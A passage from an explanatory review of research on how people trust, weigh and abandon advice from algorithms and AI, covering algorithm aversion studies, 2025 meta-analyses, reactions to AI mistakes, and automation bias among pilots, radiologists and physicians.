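Logg and colleagues gave all participants the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In each of the experiments below, the advice was an average of many people's guesses, so both labels were true.

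| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" label | Weight of advice, "people" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether one person would be attracted to another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 other researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, these researchers wrongly expected people to give less weight to the algorithm than to the humans.

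When people could get advice about the stranger's weight from either an algorithm or another participant, 39 of 52 also chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues then borrowed the airline task, but didn't let anyone see the model's record. 88% of people bet on the model over another participant, but only 66% bet on it over themselves. Some of what looks like dislike of algorithms is therefore people preferring their own judgement, which would also make them give less weight to a human's advice.

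Experts showed no such preference for the algorithm. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either kind of advice, and less than people usually do in such experiments. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labeled as human, but the professionals did worse than the public when it was labeled as an algorithm's, because they discounted advice that would have helped them.

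A plausible reason is that the professionals were confident in their own knowledge of the subject, since they discounted advice from humans too. But the groups also differed in other ways. For instance, the professionals were older on average, and all but three were men.

Even people who prefer algorithms may use them too little. Logg and colleagues told another 671 people that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm had averaged the estimates of 314 people. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the human's advice and 1 for the algorithm's, but people used 0.24 and 0.34. They relied more on the algorithm than on the human, but they underused the algorithm's advice by a much larger margin.

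### Before and after an error

Logg and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict the earlier ones. Their participants had not seen the algorithm's record. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. Both sets of results could come from the same starting belief, that algorithms are good with numbers. People who hold this belief would give an algorithm's advice extra weight at first, then revise the belief after seeing the algorithm err.

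This is a sensible reading, but neither set of experiments fully tested it. If people hold machines to a higher standard, an algorithm should lose more influence than a human adviser after the same bad advice. Leffrang and colleagues tested this with 87 people in the UK, who managed imaginary flood defences over ten rounds. In each round, participants forecast a river's water level, saw a forecast from an "algorithm" or an "expert", revised their own and then learned the true level. The advisers' forecasts were the same under both labels. The first was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their initial tokens. All the later advice was good.

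The algorithm did not lose more influence than the expert after the bad advice. Over the following rounds, people increased their use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's. Across the whole experiment, they gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.40 and the expert's 0.31.

The experiment was small and could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they could tell that one terrible forecast was unusual. The business-school model made repeated errors, so people who watched it had no similar reason to see a bad forecast as unusual.

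How researchers measure reliance may also matter, as Harvey and De Baets found in other forecasting tasks. The 2015 studies made people choose one forecaster, while the flood experiment let them move part of the way towards the advice.

An older experiment also suggests that errors don't always drive people away. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer a computer system's advice after seeing it err.

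There is good evidence that seeing a model make mistakes can lead people to abandon it when they would otherwise have chosen it, at least when the alternative is their own judgement or another person's. There is weaker evidence that people forgive humans more readily than machines for the same mistake. The kind of mistake probably matters too, since a forecast that misses by 20 percentiles is very different from an obviously wrong answer.

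### What the meta-analyses found

Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, appeared in 2025. Both measure people's preference between AI and humans with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Here a positive d means people favoured the AI over the human, and a negative d means the reverse. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

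*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Coders rated the situations in the studies on both points. When both conditions held, people favoured AI (d = 0.27); otherwise, they favoured humans (d = −0.50).

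MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or judging the period of a painting, but resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films. AI does at least as well as humans at the last two tasks, but people want someone to consider them as individuals.

A supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the studies into four groups, using the median rating on each scale as the cut-off.

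| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Beliefs about the machine matter, but so does the kind of task, and belief in AI's ability was not enough when people wanted personal treatment. Results also varied a lot within each group. Even where AI seemed more capable and the task impersonal, the range expected to contain 80% of true effects ran from −0.26 to 0.66. Coders rated how capable AI generally seemed in each situation, so the ratings can't show what any particular participant believed.

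*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight overall preference for humans (d = −0.21). The preference weakened from −0.47 in 2010–2014 to −0.42 in 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on, according to the detailed results in *Descriptive Statistics*. The most recent studies were from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to today's chatbots.

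The change also depended on what researchers measured. From 2020, people showed no preference for humans when judging qualities such as competence (d = 0.02), but they still favoured humans in their feelings (d = −0.17) and behaviour (d = −0.19). So people can think a machine is as good as a human and still be less willing to use it.

The preference for humans also depended on how studies presented the AI's performance. It was strong when they presented the AI as worse than the human (d = −0.53), weaker when they presented the two as equal (−0.23), and too small to distinguish from zero when they presented the AI as better (−0.11). But most of the results came from studies that gave no such comparison. A preference for humans in those studies isn't necessarily algorithm aversion, since participants may have believed that the human was more accurate.

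People preferred human experts to AI (−0.27) but had no preference between AI and ordinary people (0.01). This may explain why the results of Logg and colleagues, who mostly compared algorithms with ordinary people, seem unusual compared with the rest of the literature.

Both meta-analyses found that people are less favourable to AI when the same participants judge both an AI and a human, as they do when choosing between them. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms, but Zehnle and colleagues found that robots were the least popular form of AI. The second finding rests on only 13 results, and the studies may have used robots for very different jobs.

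Neither meta-analysis compared studies in which people had seen the AI make a mistake with studies in which they hadn't. Both are useful evidence about people's prior opinions of machines, but they don't settle whether a mistake reduces trust in a machine more than it reduces trust in a human.

### Where starting beliefs come from

If the effect of an error depends on what people expected, whoever sets those expectations can influence how people react. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told participants that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, and Logg and colleagues repeated much of that description in their airline task. A less flattering description might have made participants less keen on the model at first and less disappointed by its errors.

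*In Praise of Computation* found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings were about equally divided. Many became more likely to choose the algorithm once they learned something about it, but many others ignored the information.

In a 2023 experiment described in MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, researchers from MIT and Arizona State University had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They changed people's beliefs about the chatbot's motives by telling one group that it cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

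The chatbots were the same in all three groups, but people who had heard that theirs was caring rated its advice more highly. Of the people given this favourable description, 88% thought the chatbot empathetic, and 79% of those given a neutral description thought it neutral, but only 44% of those given a warning believed it. The descriptions had stronger effects on people who used the GPT-3 chatbot.

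The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared about them wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer too, while conversations with a supposedly manipulative chatbot became more negative. The Bayesian calculations in the previous section assumed that a chatbot's answers don't depend on what the user thinks of it. In this experiment they did, so users could help create the evidence that supported their first impression. But the experiment measured opinions of the chatbot and did not test whether people would forgive it for a wrong answer.

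Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it. This was because they were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seemed to require human qualities, not because they thought it more capable.

Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with high levels of education and internet use. This is consistent with the literacy result, though countries differ in many other ways. In the weight-guessing experiment, however, people who were better with numbers relied more on the algorithm's advice. Perhaps being good with numbers helps people see why an average of many guesses is useful, while knowing how AI works makes a chatbot less impressive.

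None of these studies shows how someone in awe of AI reacts when it makes a mistake. The person might lose that awe, or might assume that the machine had a reason for the mistake.

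## Which mistakes do people take as proof that a system is no good?

The journalist in the factory-fire example stopped using the chatbot after it got wrong a figure that anyone could have copied from the inquiry's report. A wrong answer to a harder question, such as how the fire started, might have done less damage. People judge one another this way. Even a good accountant might misread an obscure tax treaty, but probably wouldn't struggle to add up. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way, even though the tasks AI fails at aren't always the ones people fail at.

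### Failing at something easy

Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is easy or hard for AI. Their model has two parts. In the first, people judging performance in a field such as maths imagine that each person or machine has a single level of ability, that more ability improves the chance of success on every task, and that harder tasks lower everyone's chances.

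Suppose strong students solve 99% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 10%. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then watches the student try one problem. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| What the teacher sees | Probability that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Success on a hard problem | 83% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% |
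| Failure on a hard problem | 36% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 5% |

Failing an easy problem is much stronger evidence that a student is weak than failing a hard one. Weak students fail easy problems 20 times as often as strong students do (20% against 1%), but they fail hard problems less than twice as often (90% against 50%).

The second part of the model is the projection itself:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

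Someone with a λ of 0 knows which tasks are hard for AI, while someone with a λ of 1 judges entirely by what is hard for people. Both update their beliefs using Bayes' rule. Suppose an AI fails equally often on problems people find easy and problems they find hard. Its failures on the easy problems are then no worse a sign than its failures on the hard ones, but the person with a λ of 1 will treat them as near-proof of incompetence.

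### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans didn't predict an AI's results. They took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of online participants who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the problems almost everyone got right.

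The researchers then asked 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person had solved various problems, and 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had. Participants first tried each problem themselves and earned small bonuses for accurate predictions. Neither group knew about the other.

On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was about right. But their estimates fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, even though its actual success rate hardly changed. If 10 percentage points more people had failed one problem than another, participants thought ChatGPT was 3.2 points less likely to solve the harder one, and a human about 6.6 points less likely.

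People may have projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT quite thoroughly, and the slope for ChatGPT may be gentler because they also thought it was better at maths than most humans. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans had a similar slope of 3.5 points.

Dreyfuss and Raux also asked participants to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, then revise their estimate after seeing how it had done on a different problem. In the researchers' regressions, seeing it fail an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than seeing it fail a hard one. Seeing it solve a hard problem raised them by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one. People took mistakes on easy problems as a worse sign, but the difference was modest. This may be because they were predicting performance on a hard problem, which could have made an easy one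 seem less relevant.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so its scores don't show what current models can do. The experiment is evidence about people, who expected the AI to struggle with what humans find hard, even though human difficulty didn't predict its performance. It took place in 2023, when few participants had much experience with chatbots, and some users may have learned since then that AI's strengths differ from their own.

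### All or nothing

If people project fully, they should end up using an AI for everything or for nothing. Suppose an AI is better than humans at hard problems but worse at easy ones. People who see it beat humans at hard problems will conclude that it has more ability and give it the easy ones too. If they see it lose at easy problems, they will conclude that it has less ability and stop using it for hard ones. In this model, the best arrangement, using the AI only for hard problems, never lasts. People who give up on the AI may never return to it, because they get no further evidence about it.

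Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people and two sets of maths problems. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. In 60 practice rounds, participants gave a problem to either a human or the AI and saw whether it was solved. They then chose a human or the AI to solve ten more problems of each type.

The best choice was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving the AI every problem would yield 13.2, and giving it none would yield 10.1. In this case, not using the AI at all would have lost people over three times as many correct answers as using it for everything.

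Half the participants met an AI called Morgan, with a human-like logo, and the other half met a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. The best choice was made by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group. The researchers think a human-like presentation encourages projection. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations, but that didn't explain the whole difference.

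An earlier round of the experiment, with 309 people, is a reason for some caution. Fewer people again gave everything to the black box, but participants weren't more likely to make the best choice. In that round, the researchers hadn't labeled the problems as grade-school or high-school level, and many participants misjudged which set was harder for humans.

### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

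Mistakes can also seem inhuman even when the task isn't easy. Dreyfuss and Raux studied such mistakes with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matched each question to a library of answers that the site's staff had checked. When it failed, it typically gave a good answer to a different question.

The researchers picked five pairs from about 2,200 real conversations. In each pair, two users asked the same thing and got equally useless answers, but one misunderstanding was more human than the other. For instance, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey once explained where in the car to install a seat, and another time discussed brands of baby food. To choose the pairs, the researchers had parents rate how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way.

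They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. One group saw the more humanlike misunderstandings and the other saw the stranger ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell about 75% more among those who saw the stranger mistakes. Their estimates of how often Dewey answered correctly also fell about 80% more.

At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the more humanlike mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. That is about 15 people and 6 people, so these usage figures are much weaker evidence than the trust ratings.

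Dreyfuss and Raux argue that Dewey's stranger mistakes were no worse a sign of its overall quality than its other mistakes. Most of its answers were very useful. Dewey picks the answer with the highest matching score, but it measures similarity differently from a human, so an answer that looks absurd to a parent can be close to the right one by Dewey's measure. A parent who doesn't know how Dewey works can't be expected to see this. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice about baby food would probably be confused or not listening, and it is natural to suspect something similar of a chatbot.

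Strange mistakes are less likely to mislead people because they are easy to notice. Someone who asks which car seat to buy and gets advice about baby food will see the mistake, but a plausible recommendation for the wrong seat could mislead them. If people lose the most trust over absurd answers, they may be reacting least to the mistakes that are most likely to fool them.

### Which answers change people's minds

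Researchers had seen mistakes on easy tasks reduce trust in much simpler machines. In experiments published in 2006, people searched for targets with an automated aid. Some saw it fail on easy trials, and others only on difficult ones. Those who saw the easy failures trusted it less and overruled it more often on difficult trials, and they performed worse overall as a result. It made little difference whether the aid had missed a target or raised a false alarm.

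In such tasks, a mistake on an easy trial may reduce trust more partly because people can spot it. If they can plainly see a target, they know the aid has missed it, but on a difficult trial they may not be sure who is wrong. That can't explain the ChatGPT results, because Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether each answer was right. Outside the laboratory, the two effects probably reinforce each other.

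Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, used a much wider range of questions, from 79 sets on subjects such as law, literature and logic. They collected 18,972 judgements. For each, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate.

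People usually don't judge a whole system by one answer. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates. A correct answer about a sitcom, for example, had little effect on whether they thought the model could do arithmetic.

To find the exceptions, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. For random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about color was unlikely to change anyone's view of whether an AI could answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. This fits the teacher's reasoning about easy problems. The percentages only measure how likely people are to revise their estimates, not how much they revise them.

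The researchers also compared people's predicted expectations with the real results of eight language models, all now old. They varied how sure a user would have to be before relying on a model. If 50% was enough, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. If users needed to be 99% sure, as they might for medical advice, GPT-4 matched expectations worst, though the eight scores were very close at that level. Vafa and colleagues think that seeing a capable model succeed makes people too confident about the rest of its answers.

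### Serious mistakes, late mistakes and runs of mistakes

People also care whether a mistake does harm, and even an easily avoided one may do none. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were either looking for military threats or protecting children from harmful images on social media. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI made no mistakes for some people and raised one false alarm for others, either at the start, at the end or at a random point. Other people had already judged how severe each possible mistake was.

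Average trust was lower in the groups assigned severe mistakes (3.03 out of 5) than in those assigned mild ones (3.27). One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last.

The clear differences between individual groups all came from the military scenario. Timing may have mattered there because participants rated the AI straight after the final image, so those who saw a late mistake had no chance to see it get later images right. Some low trust was reasonable whatever the timing, since a system that made one false alarm in every 14 images would make about 70 in every thousand. But the error rate was the same for everyone who saw a mistake, and their trust still depended on which mistake they saw and when.

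*To Err is (Not) Human* reports that consumers believe AI makes fewer mistakes than humans but is more likely to make a severe one. Someone who believes this may see a severe mistake by an AI as typical of AI, but see the same mistake by a human as bad luck.

Someone who believes that an AI's mistakes are rarer but more serious than a human's could have good reason to reject the AI, even if it is more accurate. If an AI makes one mistake in 100 decisions and it costs $1,000, while a human makes five that cost $100 each, the AI's mistakes cost twice as much in total. Whether the belief is true depends on the system and the job.

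A run of mistakes might also seem more damning than the same number spread out. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people and analysed the responses of 810. Each participant saw 24 records, each showing eight successes and failures. The records were identical in all three groups, but one group was told they came from AI models predicting share prices, another from humans doing the same, and the third from dice. After each record, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success.

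People were more likely to count on a success after a record of mostly successes than after one of mostly failures. The difference was 61 percentage points for humans, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The results for AI and humans did not differ significantly in a simple statistical test, but the reaction to humans was somewhat stronger in a regression. There was no sign that people held a poor record against an AI more than against a person.

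The order of successes and failures made almost no difference for AI or humans. With dice, though, people were about 14 percentage points less likely to count on a success if the earlier successes had come late in the record, apparently because they expected their luck to turn. Late mistakes did damage trust in the image classifier, but mainly when they were severe mistakes in a military setting, whereas no wrong prediction about a share price stood out as worse than the rest.

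Participants then learned how many of their own judgments had been right, and chose an AI or a human for one last round. Among those who had been judging AI, 65% stayed with AI after good results and 47% after bad ones. Among those who had been judging humans, 25% stayed with humans after good results and 12% after bad ones. Bad results made people less likely to stay with either source, and the size of the drop did not clearly differ. Most people who left the humans chose an AI whose record they had never seen.

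### From one task to another

Chatbots do many different jobs, so a mistake in one can affect how people use them for the rest. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

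People carried part of their opinion of the AI into the next task. If their opinion was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone whose confidence fell by 40 points because of bad answers to grammar questions would therefore start the next task roughly 12 to 17 points less confident than they otherwise would have.

Part of this link could arise because some people are more optimistic about AI in general. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's expectations for the next. Because the order of the tasks was random, this suggests that people carried their experience over from one task to the next.

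Within each task, people reacted less to the AI's answers than their own predictions implied. Before starting, they said how they would revise their estimates after one right answer and after one wrong one. Biswas and colleagues used these replies to calculate how much each person should revise their estimate in each round under Bayes' rule. People actually revised their estimates by about half that much. Most participants evidently didn't treat a single wrong answer as proof of failure, although little was at stake in these tasks and the mistakes were not chosen to be shocking.

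### From one AI to all AI

People may also blame systems that had nothing to do with a mistake. In 13 experiments on government uses of AI, with 3,724 participants, people who learned that one algorithm had failed were quick to expect other algorithms to fail. They generalized less from one human's failure to other humans. The researchers called this algorithmic transference and attributed it to people's tendency to see AI systems as much alike and humans as individuals.

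Biswas and colleagues describe two more recent findings of this kind. Richardson and colleagues found that a poor experience with one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues found that people who had seen one AI cause harm became more distrustful of AI in general. This effect was stronger than the effect of seeing one human cause harm on distrust of humans in general.

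This could help explain why people can judge a machine's record much as they judge a human's, yet generalize more from its failures. The participants who read records of share-price predictions only had to decide whether to rely on the same forecaster again. Someone who hears that a government algorithm has wrongly refused people benefits may go on to distrust another department's algorithm, whereas a human official's mistake would more likely affect only that official's reputation.

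### When these inferences are sound

It makes sense to generalize from one mistake if its cause would produce others elsewhere. Two chatbots that run on the same model will probably share many faults, so a mistake by one is evidence about the other. The same mistake is much weaker evidence about a system that reads X-rays, which may have little in common with a chatbot except that people call both AI.

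Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between their tasks as irrational, because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict for a user who doesn't know how strongly an AI's skills are correlated. Suppose that accuracy varies equally across AI systems on two tasks, and that the two accuracies are linearly related with a correlation of 0.3. If a system turns out to be 40 points less accurate than expected on the first task, the best estimate of its accuracy on the second falls by 0.3 × 40, or 12 points. Carrying over 3 or 4 points in every 10 is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks the correlation is 0.3 or 0.4. The reasonable amount rises with the correlation, from nothing for skills that vary independently to more than 4 points in every 10 for closely related ones.

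Dreyfuss and Raux also decline to call human projection a bias. A new user knows little about how an AI works, and what is hard for people may be the best guide available. Learning about each kind of task separately avoids some false conclusions but takes much longer. How well projection works depends on how closely an AI's failures match the human pattern, which can vary between models.

When a system's mistakes don't follow the pattern people expect, even a better system can be worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that always get arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who understands the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may assume that it can do all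 maths, and will then get wrong answers to every single-variable problem. But someone who first sees the second model fail at single-variable calculus may never try it on the multivariable problems, which it would always solve.

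## When do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Someone who acts on a machine's wrong answer and never finds out has no reason to trust the machine less, and may well do the same thing again. Psychologists began to study this problem, which they called automation bias, in the 1990s, when computers in aircraft cockpits were taking over jobs such as watching the instruments.

### Students in a flight simulator

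In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half the students, the automated aid announced these events and told them what to press.

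Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

An omission error means missing an event because the aid didn't announce it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2 of them. A commission error means following the aid's instruction when other information contradicts it. Students made an average of 3.9 out of six possible commission errors. Only one student made none, and 23% made all six.

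Over all 100 events, the students with the aid responded correctly to 89 and the students without it to 84, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) nonetheless treated the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

### Belief in the machine or saved effort?

One explanation for automation bias is that people think the machine knows better than they do, so they might read a gauge that contradicts it and still trust the machine. Another is that checking takes effort, which seems unnecessary when the machine is usually right, so they wouldn't look at the gauge.

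The students who had the aid did not seem to think it was infallible. They all remembered that the gauges were always right, and on average they thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Even so, those who believed that following the aid made them more accurate made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59). So did those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map (0.66). Both explanations therefore have some support, but the students answered these questions after the flights, so their experience may have shaped their answers.

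Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka describes this result the other way round, as if students who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors. But the students had estimated how often the aid failed, so the negative correlation means that those who gave higher estimates made fewer errors. They may have doubted the aid because they had been checking it and had found mistakes.

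A second experiment in the same report, with 144 students, tried several remedies. Three made no difference: adding a co-pilot to help watch the instruments, printing "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students that they must check. Explaining automation bias to students in advance reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. Perhaps a warning helps people question an instruction in front of them, but does little to remind them to look for something nobody has announced.

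Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort more directly in the emissions-checking job described earlier. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked an AI suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type corrections rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions.

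### Doctors with wrong advice

Professionals make these errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

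A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine people read brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group isn't many, but both experiments suggest that experience protects people from following the AI's mistakes, presumably because experts have firmer opinions of their own.

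Language models can mislead doctors in a different way, since they give written reasoning as well as a conclusion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using such models and evaluating their output. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted the model.

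Expert graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning at 85% on average in the group with unaltered advice and 73% in the group with errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only for the three patients they concerned, the drop was about 28 points per patient. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how these physicians would have done with no advice. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether the training helped, but 20 hours of it wasn't enough to stop wrong advice from lowering scores.

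### Who still says "I don't know"?

In all these experiments, people had to give an answer or take an action. Outside the laboratory they can often decline, which may be wise if they know nothing about the subject. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether a chatbot's advice affects people's willingness to decline. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always say that they didn't know.

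The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, because a language model trained on text would probably make something up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost everything wrong. One of its answers was that a character in an Italian comedy drove a Fiat 500, when she drove a Toyota Aygo. The three more capable models they tried often answered the other questions correctly, but all of them failed to name the right car.

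In the first experiment, some participants could send each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in the later experiments the researchers showed people wrong answers recorded during the first experiment. In the last three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. In the fourth and fifth experiments, the researchers reminded people of this rule at every question. In the fifth, they also showed the AI's answer without waiting for a request.

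| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third (812), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
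| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People almost never answered "I don't know" when AI advice was available. In the unpaid groups of the last three experiments combined, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without advice to 9.2% with it. Yet in the third experiment, where participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, the average rose from 30 to 76 among unpaid participants and from 38 to 74 among paid ones.

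Payment made people more careful. In the third experiment, participants with access to AI consulted it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions when they were paid and 5.4 when they weren't. In the fourth, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. Paid participants with AI also got more answers right, and in the last two experiments they said "I don't know" more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. They conclude that people with AI can still use their own judgement but are less willing to.

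Payment had a small effect compared with the AI. In the fourth experiment, paid participants could answer "I don't know" to every question without losing money. The figures imply that, over the six questions, those without AI lost about 3 cents on average, while those with AI lost about 36 cents.

These people may have reasoned sensibly. Someone who has no idea of the answer and copies a chatbot's should be as confident in it as they are in the chatbot. Average confidence of 76 would then mean that people expected the chatbot to be right about three quarters of the time, and under the payment rule any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right was worth giving. Their mistake would be their prior belief about the chatbot's accuracy, which may have been reasonable for most questions but was badly wrong for these.

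But people can't have used the AI only when they knew nothing, because then those with AI would have given as many right answers as those without it. They gave far fewer, so some must have dropped a right answer, or the beginnings of one, for the chatbot's wrong one. Many of these right answers were probably guesses, given how unsure people were without AI. The scoring may also have favoured vague answers. The list of acceptable answers for the Toyota included "a car", so a person who remembered only that much could be marked right, while a person who copied "Fiat 500" was marked wrong.

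### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In the film experiments, people could hardly have worked out the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead used seven puzzles that people could solve by thinking, but that suggest a wrong answer straight away. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

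The first of their three main experiments tested 359 people in a laboratory. One group solved the puzzles alone, and the other could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers secretly made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

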